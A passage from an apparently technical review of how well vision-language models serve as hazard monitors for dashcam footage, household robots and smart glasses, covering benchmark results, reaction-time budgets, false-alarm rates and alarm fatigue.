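The editing model didn't always follow the prompt. Two people compared the removal version with the original, frame by frame, for a random 100 of the 207 clips. The road user was gone in 81 clips and was still visible, or replaced by another, in 19. In 33 of the 81 successful removals, something else had also changed, usually because the editing model had deleted other road users. The checkers agreed in 96 clips on whether the road user was gone, but in only 71 on whether the rest of the scene was intact, so the first judgment is more reliable.

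A new observer, who had seen none of the originals, then watched the same 100 removal windows mixed with 20 unedited ones. This observer agreed with the three raters on 19 of the 20 unedited windows. In the table, a negative number means the model warned more often after the attempted removal.

| Model | Fall in warnings, 81 successful removals | Fall in warnings, 19 failed removals | Warnings left in the 81 | Of these, shared by the observer |
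|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 points | −5.3 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.1 | −10.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.7 | 0.0 | 25 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 51.9 | −15.8 | 10 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.7 | −15.8 | 31 | 2 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 17.3 | +10.5 | 8 | 0 |

The clips where removal failed serve as an unplanned control, because they went through the same editing but the road user stayed in the picture. Warnings on these clips didn't fall reliably for any model, though with only 19 clips, a moderate change could have gone undetected.

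The observer warned after 13 of the 19 failed removals but only 6 of the 81 successful ones. Four of those six warnings concerned the path of the camera car. In one clip, the driver had swerved while closing on a car ahead, and with that car erased, the observer reported that the driver seemed to "swerve/lose control". A warning after a successful removal can be reasonable, just as the driver at the red light should still wait.

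Newer editing methods may solve part of this problem. *VOID* (2026) describes a method that removes both an object and its effects on other objects. It was trained on about 4,500 pairs of videos, including simulations run with and without the object. The method might straighten the path of another car that swerved because of the object. Straightening the camera car's own path would be harder, because everything in view would have to shift.

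The observer shared only 5 of the 56 remaining warnings from Opus and GLM, so that explanation doesn't account for most of them. The rest look like the same oversensitivity that the models showed before the onset. Among the 184 clips with a window from before the onset, GLM warned in 46.7% of the originals during that window and in 46.7% of the removal versions just before the accident. For Opus, the corresponding rates were 55% and 43%.

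#### Was it this road user, or just less traffic?

Vasileva didn't include a control version that removes a harmless road user. The road user that causes the accident is often large and close to the camera, so erasing it also leaves the road emptier, and a model that reacts to heavy traffic in general would warn less. *CausalAgents* shows that this is a real possibility. A sixth version that erases an uninvolved car of similar size would be worthwhile.

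A model's stated reasons cannot replace such a control. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. When the team erased an object the reasoning had mentioned, the new reasoning left it out, but the planned path didn't always match the new reasoning. A developer should therefore measure changes in the alarm as well as in the explanation.

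Their preparation is also worth copying. Five people rated three removal tools, and ObjectClear scored highest, averaging 4.61 out of 5, partly because it also erases the object's shadows and reflections. The team then excluded failed edits. Including them, as Vasileva's 207-clip results do, makes the effect of removal look smaller than it is.

The edits cover only dashcam accidents that involve another road user. Removing a person from the video would be less informative in many homes, where the danger often lies in what the person is doing. If the infant were erased from the crib footage and the model then gave no warning, that would show only that it doesn't warn about empty cribs. A better edit would keep the infant in the crib but sitting down. The licence for SmartHome-Bench forbids edited copies, so a developer would need other footage.

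### Presence is not motion

The removal test gives good evidence that the models' warnings depend on the road user being in the picture, but it doesn't show that they depend on how the road user moves. In one clip, all six models warned half a second before an impact with a motorcyclist, and none did after Vasileva removed the motorcyclist. A model that received only a still of a motorcycle close to the camera could give the same answers.

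The recoloured version can't separate these explanations because it preserves both the road user's position and its movement. The within-clip score can't separate them either. A vehicle on a collision course usually looks larger half a second after the onset than a second before it, so a model could raise its rating by judging only the last frame of each window.

A developer can test whether the earlier frames contribute to the effect by rerunning the recoloured and removal versions with only the last frame. If removal lowers warnings by 50 points with the full window and by 48 with one frame, the earlier frames add almost nothing. If it lowers them by only 20 points with one frame, the earlier frames matter a great deal. The best time to test is soon after the onset, when the vehicle is still far enough away that its movement determines whether it is dangerous.

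Adding a hazard to a real scene allows a stricter test. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) renders three-dimensional pedestrians and cars into real driving scenes, at points the camera car would reach within half a second to two seconds. In one version a pedestrian stands in the car's path, and in another a pedestrian walks into it at 1.4 metres per second. A developer could use the same technique to make matched pairs of clips from real scenes. For example, a car with its lights off could creep forwards out of a driveway in one clip and reverse into it in the other, ending in the same position in both.

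## Using the warnings on a robot

A robot that detects a hazard can stop, slow down or reach out by itself, which saves the seconds a caregiver would need to cross the room. But the robot can't respond until the model produces its output, and general-purpose models often take several seconds.

### The time budget

After the first visible sign of danger, the monitor waits for its next frame, the model processes it, and the robot stops. A warning can prevent the accident only if

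wait + inference + stopping < time from hazard onset to accident

A robot that moves at speed v and brakes at a steady rate a takes v/a seconds to stop. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) set a similar time budget for mobile robots, with an added safety margin, in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*.

HD-Guard, a monitor that Pu and colleagues built for household robots, has an average model delay of 3.1 seconds. It samples one frame per second while nothing looks wrong, so it can take up to a second to capture a new hazard. A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. With the full one-second wait, the robot would need 4.6 seconds and 4.35 metres to stop, so it would hit a person standing 4 metres ahead.

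The median hazard durations in PaSBench-Video give a rough idea of what this budget rules out, although few of those hazards involve robots.

| Footage | Median time from onset to accident | Time left after 4.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday mishaps (Oops!) | 2.1 s | None |
| Driving | 2.2 s | None |
| Surveillance cameras | 4.8 s | 0.2 s |
| Generated care scenes | 7 s | 2.4 s |
| Home cameras | 11.9 s | 7.3 s |

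Most collisions, slips and dropped objects happen too fast for such a monitor, but it could still help with the infant on the crib rail. In the earlier timeline, a robot beside the crib had to start reaching within seven seconds after the climb began. Waiting and inference take up to 4.1 seconds, which leaves at least 2.9 seconds if the model recognises the danger in the first frame it receives.

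The rest of the system also adds delay. In one of Pu and colleagues' clips, a robot watering a plant spills water on a radio. HD-Guard correctly signaled a stop at 2.33 seconds, before the water reached the radio at 2.60 seconds. But other delays added 1.56 seconds, so the robot didn't stop until 3.89 seconds. A developer should therefore measure the delay from the camera to the motors, and plan for slow responses as well as average ones.

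Driving slowly is a simple way to leave more room to stop. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot in the example would travel only about 1.25 metres before stopping. Slowing down doesn't help with hazards that the robot's movement doesn't cause, such as the infant's climb.

### Naming the last moment to intervene

Jindal and colleagues used ASIMOV-2.0 to test how well models from 2025 judged physical danger. On written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy at choosing the most likely injury from four options. On the benchmark's 287 generated video clips, accuracy was 40 points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Opus 4.1, with a smaller drop for Gemini.

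The written and filmed scenarios aren't the same, so some of the drop may come from differences in difficulty. But a written scenario also describes much of what the model would have to perceive for itself in a video. One example states that a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, while a camera might show only a child chewing something small.

The models also had to name the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and 56% were within half a second of the human answer. That is fairly accurate, given how much the raters' own answers could differ.

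This result is weaker evidence that Gemini could run a robot. The question is when someone could have intervened in a finished clip, so it tests hindsight. Jindal and colleagues also accept answers up to half a second after the human one, which by definition come too late to prevent the injury. A monitor that recognised the last moment to intervene only when it arrived would also be too late, by the length of its own delay. A robot needs a model that can predict this moment several seconds ahead.

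Smaller models, which are easier to run on a robot, did worse. On the written scenarios, GPT-5 mini scored 20 points below GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury.

Google has since reported progress with Gemini Robotics-ER, a line of models for reasoning about what a robot's cameras show. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports Google's finding that these models improved on Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written injury scenarios and 10% on video ones. This comparison measures how well the models recognise a risk, not how well they time an intervention. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, describes a model that checks raw video instead of snapshots for failures during a task, such as spills and slips. Detecting a spill early can help a robot limit the damage, but it does not prevent the spill. Google also reports significant gains in following safety instructions and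 on a test of human proximity.

### HomeSafe-Bench: detecting a robot's own mistakes

HomeSafe-Bench tests whether a model can stop a household robot from causing harm. Pu and colleagues gave each model video in two-second windows, at ten frames per second, with the time printed on every frame. A new window started every 1.5 seconds. The model answered "safe" or named the time at which the danger began.

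A warning earns 100 points if it comes between the intent onset and the intervention deadline. Judging from the published scores, it earns 50 points in the 0.2 seconds between that deadline and the point of no return, 25 between the point of no return and the impact, and none if it comes too early or after the impact. The weighted score is the average over all 438 clips.

| System | Clips with any warning | Too early | On time | After impact or never | Weighted score |
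|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% | 8.7% | 28.4 |
| HD-Guard | 86.5% | 24.9% | 15.1% | 32.2% | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.0% | 47.0% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% | 29.2% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 18.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 74.4% | 45.0% | 12.8% | 29.7% | 17.8 |

Detection rates are a poor guide to how useful a model's warnings are. Claude Opus 4.1 warned in 93.6% of clips, but at least two-thirds of its warnings came before the robot had done anything dangerous. The best model, InternVL3.5-8B, warned on time in fewer than a quarter of clips. These models all date from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

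Even the on-time figures are too favorable to the single models, because the score uses the time given in the model's answer. A model given the window from 3 to 5 seconds can answer "3.2", and the test counts this as a warning at 3.2 seconds. A real robot could not have received that warning until after 5 seconds, once the model had processed the window.

#### HD-Guard's fast screener and slow reasoner

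HD-Guard divides the work between two models. The fast screener, MiniCPM-o-4.5, has nine billion parameters and labels each frame green, yellow or red:

- Green means that the scene looks safe, and the camera stays at one frame per second.
- Yellow means that there may be a risk. The camera speeds up to five frames per second, and the system sends recent frames to the slow reasoner, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking.
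- Red means immediate danger, and the robot stops at once.

The screener keeps running while the reasoner works. If the screener detects something worse, it can stop the robot without waiting for the reasoner's result.

This design has an average delay of 3.10 seconds, almost the same as the screener alone (3.07 seconds) and about half that of Qwen3-Omni, a larger single model (6.25 seconds). Its weighted score of 24.9 beats Qwen3-Omni's 19.4 and the screener's score of about 18, but it doesn't beat InternVL3.5-8B. The "fast" part is still too slow for most of the sudden hazards that red alerts are for, because it has a three-second delay.

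HD-Guard warns too early in far fewer clips than InternVL3.5-8B, but too late in more. It gave no warning in 13.5% of clips, but the table lists 32.2% as missed, so its warning must have come after the impact in about 19% of clips, compared with about 6% for InternVL. Pu and colleagues suggest that HD-Guard's tendency to react 2.39 seconds early makes up for its 3.10-second delay. That works on average, but the system cannot react early to a sudden hazard, and an early reaction to a slow one may be a false alarm.

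The reasoner appears to do well on hidden dangers. Pu and colleagues attribute none of HD-Guard's errors on these clips to faulty reasoning, compared with 45.6% for another version of Qwen3-VL-30B working alone. But HD-Guard's prompt includes rules such as "Sealed Container + Microwave/Heat = DANGER", which nearly state the answer to one of the paper's own examples. The general prompt for the single models has no such rules. The result may therefore be due more to the written safety rules than to the use of two models.

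A slow warning can still be useful when the danger develops slowly. In the microwave example, a robot puts a sealed plastic container inside, and the reasoner takes 4.78 seconds to flag the danger. The stop comes 1.9 seconds after the labelled point of no return. Pu and colleagues argue that the accident was still preventable, which is plausible because a container needs time to heat up.

The screener's prompt calls for a yellow label whenever the robot holds an object, reaches for one or comes near a stove or sink. A robot doing housework does these things nearly all the time, so the reasoner would rarely be idle. The benchmark can't measure how many needless stops this would cause, because every clip contains a hazard.

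#### Frame rate and missing history

Pu and colleagues also varied the camera rate that HD-Guard uses after a yellow or red label. The weighted score was 23.46 at one frame per second, 25.00 at five and 24.88 at ten. They recommend five, but the difference between five and ten is equivalent to about half a clip out of 438, which is weak evidence that either is better. Warnings were on time in 16.2% of clips at ten frames per second, compared with 13.7% at one, so a faster camera helps this system only slightly.

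Earlier frames might have helped in another clip, in which a robot is about to put frozen nuggets into hot oil. The clue that the oil will splash is the ice crystals that fall from the nuggets early on. But the reasoner received only the last two frames, according to the paper's text, or three, according to its prompt, and the ice was out of view by then. HD-Guard stopped the robot at 4.12 seconds, just after the point of no return at 4.0 seconds.

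The paper's explanation of that stop is inconsistent. According to the text, the system reacted to splashing oil, but in the printed log the reasoner's prediction was that the robot might move a hot pot. The ice plays no part in either account. An entry such as "nuggets are frozen" in a running log would have preserved that clue.

### Does a longer history help a moving robot?

In a November 2026 study, Farooq and colleagues directly tested the effect of history. They used 25 recordings of robots moving through offices, other indoor spaces and outdoor crowds, with 34,912 labelled frames in total. Three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, judged whether the situation at each frame was safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Each model had seven or eight billion parameters and no extra training for the task.

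The team tested 16 history lengths, from 2 to 32 frames including the current one. They ran each length with images alone and with added readings of the robot's movement and its distance from obstacles. The table compares the shortest and longest histories. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The first row gives the scores for a monitor that always outputs "safe", calculated from the number of frames in each class.

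| Model and input | Accuracy, 2 frames | Accuracy, 32 frames | Macro-F1, 2 frames | Macro-F1, 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 71.6% | 71.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen, images | 72.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Qwen, images and sensors | 68.6% | 72.8% | 40.7% | 44.9% |
| InternVL, images | 66.1% | 54.2% | 41.7% | 35.8% |
| InternVL, images and sensors | 59.4% | 55.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
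| LLaVA, images | 61.1% | 66.9% | 38.8% | 35.0% |
| LLaVA, images and sensors | 60.2% | 64.0% | 36.0% | 34.5% |

Longer histories did not consistently improve performance. With images alone, Qwen's accuracy did not differ reliably between any two history lengths. InternVL did reliably better with 2 frames than with 12 of the other history lengths. The strongest evidence for a long history came from Qwen with sensor readings. Its accuracy was reliably higher at 32 frames than at four other lengths, but history length had no reliable effect on its macro-F1.

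This doesn't prove that the models ignore movement. The labels depend mainly on how close the nearest person or obstacle is at that moment, which the latest frame usually shows. The study also has no single-frame condition, so it doesn't measure how much the models gain from seeing motion.

The models almost never recognised the unsafe frames. Their recall was at most 1.06%, or about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames, across all 96 combinations of model, input and history. Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur or a blocked view makes near-contact hard to see. Another likely cause is the prompt, which describes "unsafe" as contact, extreme proximity or an unavoidable collision. The unsafe label starts at 0.35 to 0.6 metres, depending on the robot, but the team left these distances out of the prompt to avoid revealing the answers. A model might therefore reasonably call a person half a metre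 away "potentially unsafe" rather than "unsafe".

#### Warnings before 86 unsafe events

For a warning system, "potentially unsafe" is the more useful answer. Farooq and colleagues counted it as a warning and checked its timing before 86 unsafe events. They considered a warning actionable if it left enough time to react and brake, plus a margin, but no more than a few seconds beyond that. The table uses the most lenient setting, which allows five extra seconds.

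| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, 30 images and sensors | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images and sensors | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, 32 images and sensors | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

InternVL with six images warned before 84 of the 86 events (97.7%), but only 18 of those warnings were actionable. The best setting, with two images, gave actionable warnings for 19 events (22.1%). That number fell to 9 when the team allowed only one extra second. History again made little difference to the number of actionable warnings, and Qwen missed more events with 32 frames than with six.

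Frequent alarms probably explain much of the high coverage. InternVL with six images classified only 54.3% of frames correctly, although 71.6% were safe, so it must have given a warning or an "unsafe" label on at least 24% of the safe frames. Farooq and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can help with early safety monitoring, but these results support that conclusion only for a monitor whose alarms have mild consequences, such as making the robot slow down.

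The three models are small and no longer new, and they were run on recordings, so no robot acted on a warning. In a live system, the reaction time in the formula would also have to include the model's delay.

### Contact between robots and people

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested larger and newer models on collisions. Their benchmark, TouchSafeBench, contains 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot follows a person around a home or moves objects in the same room. The simulator records every contact, so the labels don't depend on human judgment.

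Each test clip has three points in time. In one task, the model decides whether the robot is now touching a person, touching furniture or a wall, or touching neither. In the early-warning task, it decides whether either kind of contact is about to happen. Some safe clips are near misses, in which the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person but touches nothing during the period the warning covers.

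The table gives macro-F1 for early warning and the share of near misses that caused a false alarm. The "onboard" view combines a camera on the robot's arm with one on the person's head. "All cameras" adds two outside views, and the map shows the robot's and person's paths from above. The human column comes from one expert who judged the same kinds of clips.

| View and measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Human expert |
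|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard, macro-F1 | 41.1% | 48.0% | 42.3% | 59.9% |
| Onboard, false alarms | 77.3% | 64.0% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| All cameras, macro-F1 | 47.5% | 48.9% | 40.8% | 75.3% |
| All cameras, false alarms | 74.0% | 70.0% | 34.0% | 22.2% |
| Map, macro-F1 | 50.7% | 49.9% | 39.6% | Not tested |
| Map, false alarms | 34.0% | 28.0% | 6.0% | Not tested |

Robotics training made the model warn less often but did not make it better at telling danger from safety. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 raised far fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but its macro-F1 was no higher than theirs. Differences of less than about 20 points between false alarm rates could be due to chance.

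A map shows each path as a line, so the model doesn't have to work out movement by comparing frames. With the map, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised fewer than half as many false alarms, though the map also removes the scene's appearance, which may account for part of the change. A robot that already tracks people could draw such a map for the model, but it would still need its cameras, because all three models were worse with the map at recognising contact that was already happening.

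Contact with objects was harder to detect than contact with people. Averaged over models and inputs, accuracy on current contact was 21.5% for the surroundings and 39% for a person. When the robot was about to hit furniture or a wall, about half of the models' errors were warnings about the person instead. In one clip, a wall filled the arm camera's view, but the model dismissed it because the robot's body was behind the camera. The expert also struggled with this kind of contact when using only the onboard cameras, so those cameras probably didn't capture some of the evidence.

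Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot moving among people, with motion-capture measurements as the reference. When asked whether the robot and a person were within one metre of each other, the model was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. When asked for an early warning, it was right 66% of the time. Its answers nearly always followed from its own estimates of distance and movement, but those estimates were inaccurate. Their correlation with the measured values was only 0.24 in the first task and 0.44 in the second.

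Even perfect early warnings on TouchSafeBench would be hard for a robot to use. The clips that lead to contact with a person end 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before the contact, so a model that needs seconds to answer would respond too late. The benchmark tests perception, and a robot needs a faster system to prevent such contacts.

### Hazards and scenes that only look alarming

A household robot will see many things that look dangerous but aren't, such as a cook holding a knife. *EgoSafetyBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell these from real hazards, using 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint and labelled every half second. Of these, 800 cover routine scenes, safe scenes that look suspicious, obvious hazards, and hazards that depend on context. They include sets of scenarios that differ in only one visible cue.

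The ten models reliably recognised which videos contained a hazard, but they often missed the moments when it was present, especially if the danger depended on context. A robot needs accurate timing because stopping at the wrong moment can interrupt safe work and leave the real danger unaddressed. The matched scenarios also showed that some models seemed dependable only because they raised alarms indiscriminately.

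The other 400 scenarios each contain a sign, sticker or label that is truthful in one version and misleading in the other. For example, an electrical panel might be marked "power off" when it is live. Misleading signs made every model worse. The most easily misled models missed up to a third of hazards, while those less affected by the signs intervened too often in safe scenes. A robot's monitor should therefore check written text in the scene against other evidence, such as a voltage sensor reading or a log of the electrician's work.

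### Working beside distance sensors and protective stops

Robots already have safeguards that don't depend on a multimodal model. Wang and colleagues point to the standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, which cover speed and force limits, monitoring of the robot's distance from people, protective stops and emergency stops. A distance sensor directly measures the gap that GPT-5.5 estimated poorly. If a laser scanner and its controller respond in 0.1 seconds, the robot in the first example stops within 0.35 metres instead of 4.35.

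Distance measurements alone don't capture what objects are or what people are doing. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding* (2026) gives the example of a wet-floor sign. A scanner detects the sign as a small obstacle to drive around, but the danger is the floor near it. Distance readings also don't show that a container is sealed or that a child is reaching for an electrical outlet. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* uses a video of a child near an outlet to illustrate this kind of judgment, and presents such judgment as one of several safety layers that can each keep a hazard from becoming an accident.

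The time budget suggests that distance sensors and protective stops should handle imminent contact, while the multimodal model should watch for slower hazards that require understanding the scene. The model may slow or stop the robot, but it should never be able to cancel a protective stop or let the robot come closer to a person. In the watering clip, HD-Guard's slow reasoner took 7.11 seconds to answer "safe", long after the water had hit the radio. The screener's stop remained in effect because the system doesn't let the reasoner overrule the screener.

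The robot's response should also depend on how reliable the warning is. A robot that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish a task, given false alarm rates of 34% to 77% on near-miss videos from onboard cameras. It could instead slow down at the first warning, which does little harm if the warning is wrong, and stop if a second check confirms the danger.

Avride, which runs delivery robots on city pavements, has added a model in this supporting role. According to The Robot Report, the robots handle ordinary driving with their onboard computers, while a "VLM-watcher" in the cloud looks for unusual or sensitive situations. A cloud model adds network delay and can lose its connection, so the robot must remain safe without it. In the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare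 and transport.

A stop command also has to work in the middle of a task. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. Several avoided completing a forbidden task when they had the instruction from the start, but completed it when they took over partway through. Cutting the power may also not be enough to stop safely, since a robot that lets go of a bottle creates a new hazard. The paper's method, SAFI, trains the robot to keep holding the object instead. A developer should therefore measure the stopping time in the budget while the robot is holding something, from several points in each task.

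## Using the warnings to assist a person

A robot can carry out a stop command as soon as it arrives, but a warning to a person prevents an accident only if the person notices it, believes it and responds correctly in time. As an invented example, suppose a monitor warns in time before 70% of accidents, and the person notices 90% of those warnings, believes half of the ones they notice and responds correctly to 80% of the ones they believe. The system then prevents 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 25%, of the accidents. In this example, disbelief lowers that percentage more than the monitor's missed warnings do.

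These steps differ from one device to another. Someone wearing smart glasses is often the person in danger and can respond at once, but the alert may come while their eyes and hands are busy. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a review of smart glasses, notes that even a correct message can do harm if it interrupts a safety-critical action, blocks part of the view or repeats what the wearer already knows. In a home or care facility, the warning usually goes to someone in another room, so the time budget should include the time they take to walk there. A blind pedestrian can respond at once but can't check the warning by sight.

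*GlanceAR* (2026) tested a phone attachment that warns people of obstacles as they walk. The 11 participants had limited trust in its alerts, particularly after it missed obstacles or warned inconsistently. They trusted it more when they could check a detection against the live camera picture, which a blind user couldn't do.

### False alarms per day

A monitor that makes a decision every three seconds makes 28,800 a day, the number behind Zhao and colleagues' cost estimates. If one decision in a thousand is a false alarm, the monitor raises about 29 a day, or 864 in 30 days. The share of alerts that are true is

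hs / (hs + nf)

where h is the number of real hazards in the period, s is the share of them that the monitor catches, n is the number of decisions and f is the false alarm rate per decision. With one real hazard a month and a monitor that always catches it, the share is 1/865, or 0.12%. For half the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 864,000.

Current models give false warnings far more often than once in a thousand decisions. In PaSBench-Video, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14 false warnings per safe home or surveillance clip, roughly 9% of its decisions. At that rate, a monitor would raise about 2,500 false alarms a day.

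#### Grouping alerts or waiting for a second warning

A developer could combine consecutive warnings into one alert, or wait for two warnings in a row before alerting anyone. How much either rule helps depends on whether the errors are independent or come in bunches. In the table, one decision in a thousand is a false alarm, and the monitor always catches the month's one real hazard. In the "bunched" columns, half of all false warnings are directly followed by another.

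| Rule | Independent errors: false alerts per day | True share | Bunched errors: false alerts per day | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at every warning | 28.8 | 0.12% | 28.8 | 0.12% |
| One alert for each run of warnings | 28.8 | 0.12% | 14.4 | 0.23% |
| One alert for each run of two or more | 0.03 | 54% | 7.2 | 0.46% |

Waiting for a second warning would nearly solve the problem if errors were independent, but false warnings seem to be heavily bunched. Opus 4.7 gave no warnings in 77% of the safe home and surveillance clips, so the other clips must have averaged about 60 warnings each. Grouping would remove many of those repeats, but most of the runs would still pass a two-in-a-row rule. The decisions in that test were only 0.3 seconds apart, so bunching may be weaker with one decision every three seconds.

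Waiting for a second warning also uses up time in which a warning would be useful. In the crib example, that time is the 4.5 seconds after the climb begins. The model's first decision comes at a random moment in the first three seconds, and its second comes three seconds later. Even a model that answered instantly and never missed the danger would give its second warning in time in only half of such falls. If the model took 3.5 seconds to answer, like the fastest one in PaSBench-Video, its first warning would arrive in time in a third of cases and its second would always be too late. The rule can also miss hazards that the model recognises only intermittently. A model that recognises a hazard 70% of the time would do so twice in a row only 49% of the time, if its decisions were independent.

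If the device groups warnings by staying silent for five minutes after each alert, it won't report a real hazard that begins during that time. It could instead silence only repeated warnings about the same object, but the model would have to identify the object correctly, which models tested in PaSBench-Video often failed to do.

A system can also compare each new prediction with earlier ones without requiring an exact repeat. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with augmented-reality glasses that guide people through tasks such as making tea. In a study with 20 participants, 90% found the guidance useful. A delay of a few seconds matters much less for someone making tea than for a child climbing out of a crib.

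#### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is when people respond more slowly, or stop responding, because they hear so many alarms. Hospitals have long had this problem with alarms that sound when a patient gets out of bed. *Alarm with care*, the protocol for a trial in 30 US hospital units, describes these alarms as common despite limited evidence that they work. The harms it lists include alarm fatigue among staff, and disturbed sleep and restricted movement for patients. The trial will therefore coach hospitals to use fewer alarms.

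Using more alarms doesn't necessarily reduce falls. The American Academy of Family Physicians summarises a 2012 trial that randomised 16 hospital units. Units encouraged to use bed alarms used them on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with about 2 in the other units. The change in fall rates didn't differ significantly between the groups, though the trial was too small to rule out a benefit. The trial also doesn't show that fatigue explains the result, since nurses may have arrived too late.

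### Vinci2: deciding when to speak

An assistant on smart glasses could reduce needless alerts by using what it knows about the wearer. *Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents such an assistant and a benchmark for it, EgoServe. In 128 hours of egocentric video, EgoServe marks about 3,400 moments when an assistant should speak. Some call for an immediate safety alert, others for advice about habits that show up only over several days. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the moments from existing human annotations, and people checked its proposals.

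The assistant's software, EgoMemo, keeps three kinds of memory:

- **Written summaries over several time spans.** In recordings that last for days, a multimodal model writes a caption for every 30 seconds of video. A language model condenses the captions into five-minute summaries, and those into hourly ones.
- **A graph of relationships.** It links the people, objects and events that the captions mention.
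- **An archive of selected frames.** Software stores each frame as a list of numbers, so that it can find similar scenes later even if the captions described them poorly.

At each step, GPT-5-mini receives the latest caption and some recent context. If it needs more, it writes a query, and the software searches all three memories. A multimodal model turns the frames and captions found through the graph and the archive into short descriptions. GPT-5-mini then decides whether to speak and what to say. In principle, this kind of memory could supply the log of completed steps needed in the electrician's case.

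EgoMemo's F1 score, averaged over all ten kinds of help, was 8.0 out of 100, compared with 4.7 for GPT-5-mini without the memory system. On safety alerts, EgoMemo scored 11.4, slightly below GPT-5-mini's 12.5 but above Qwen3-VL-Plus's 5.2. If EgoMemo's precision and recall were equal, about one in nine of its safety alerts would be right, and it would miss about eight in nine of the moments that called for one.

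Even these scores are generous, because a safety alert counts as correct up to 10 or 60 seconds before or after the marked period, depending on the source of the footage. An alert could come a minute after the wearer had cut themselves and still count. With 30-second clips, the danger may also be over before the caption is generated.

Memory barely affected the safety score, which fell to 9.7 without searches of the written summaries and rose to 12.5 without the graph. This is partly because Gong and colleagues define safety alerts as needing only the current observation and its immediate context. In their example, the assistant uses only the current caption to warn someone who is scrubbing a knife with bare hands. EgoServe's results therefore provide little evidence about dangers that depend on an earlier step, as the electrician's does. The researchers also acknowledge that captions lose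 fine visual detail, which probably includes some of the movement that distinguishes a dangerous approach from a safe one.

### EgoPass-Bench: which objects matter to someone walking

A navigation aid has to work out which objects in view could affect the wearer. *EgoPass-Bench* tests this with 284 clips recorded on Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. An object is relevant if, within two seconds, it could hit the wearer or leave too little room to pass, or the wearer must start adjusting to avoid it later. The model must list every relevant object, or return an empty list if there are none.

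GPT-6 Astra, the best of 14 model set-ups, scored 55.7% on this task. Two people averaged 79.5%, and a system that always returned an empty list would score 36.8%. When nothing was relevant, Astra still named something 30% of the time. A device that queried Astra every three seconds would therefore name about six irrelevant objects or groups of objects a minute on a clear path.

Astra scored 60% when people or vehicles crossed the wearer's path, but about 30% when fixtures or plants narrowed it. This is a serious weakness for a blind user, because a cane can miss an overhanging branch.

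The models also tended to treat an approaching object as a growing danger. In one clip, a pedestrian comes closer but steps out of the way, yet six of eight models judged that the pedestrian now needed more attention. Astra made the same kind of mistake on 112 of 181 questions about objects that were becoming less of a problem. A device with this bias would warn people about pedestrians who were already getting out of the way.

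The benchmark's makers conclude that models recognise motion well but don't understand what it means for the wearer. In 394 comparisons involving the same objects, Astra was right about the object's motion 91% of the time but about its effect on the wearer's path only 67% of the time. The motion questions were evidently much easier to guess, which may explain part of this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 78% of all the motion questions correctly without seeing any frames, compared with 37% of those about the wearer's path. A high score on the motion questions is therefore weaker evidence that a model follows movement.

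On 39 questions that asked for relevant objects, adding the previous clip raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 13 points and lowered Llama 4 Scout's by 17. The sample is small, but these results give no reason to assume that adding earlier footage will improve a navigation aid.

### "Safety for Whom?": recognising harm and helping anyway

Smart glasses also answer their wearer's requests, and a request can be dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) pairs short first-person videos with 2,902 harmful spoken requests. The potential victim is the wearer, someone else in view, a specific person or group elsewhere, or nobody in particular. Language models wrote most of the requests, and people wrote 393.

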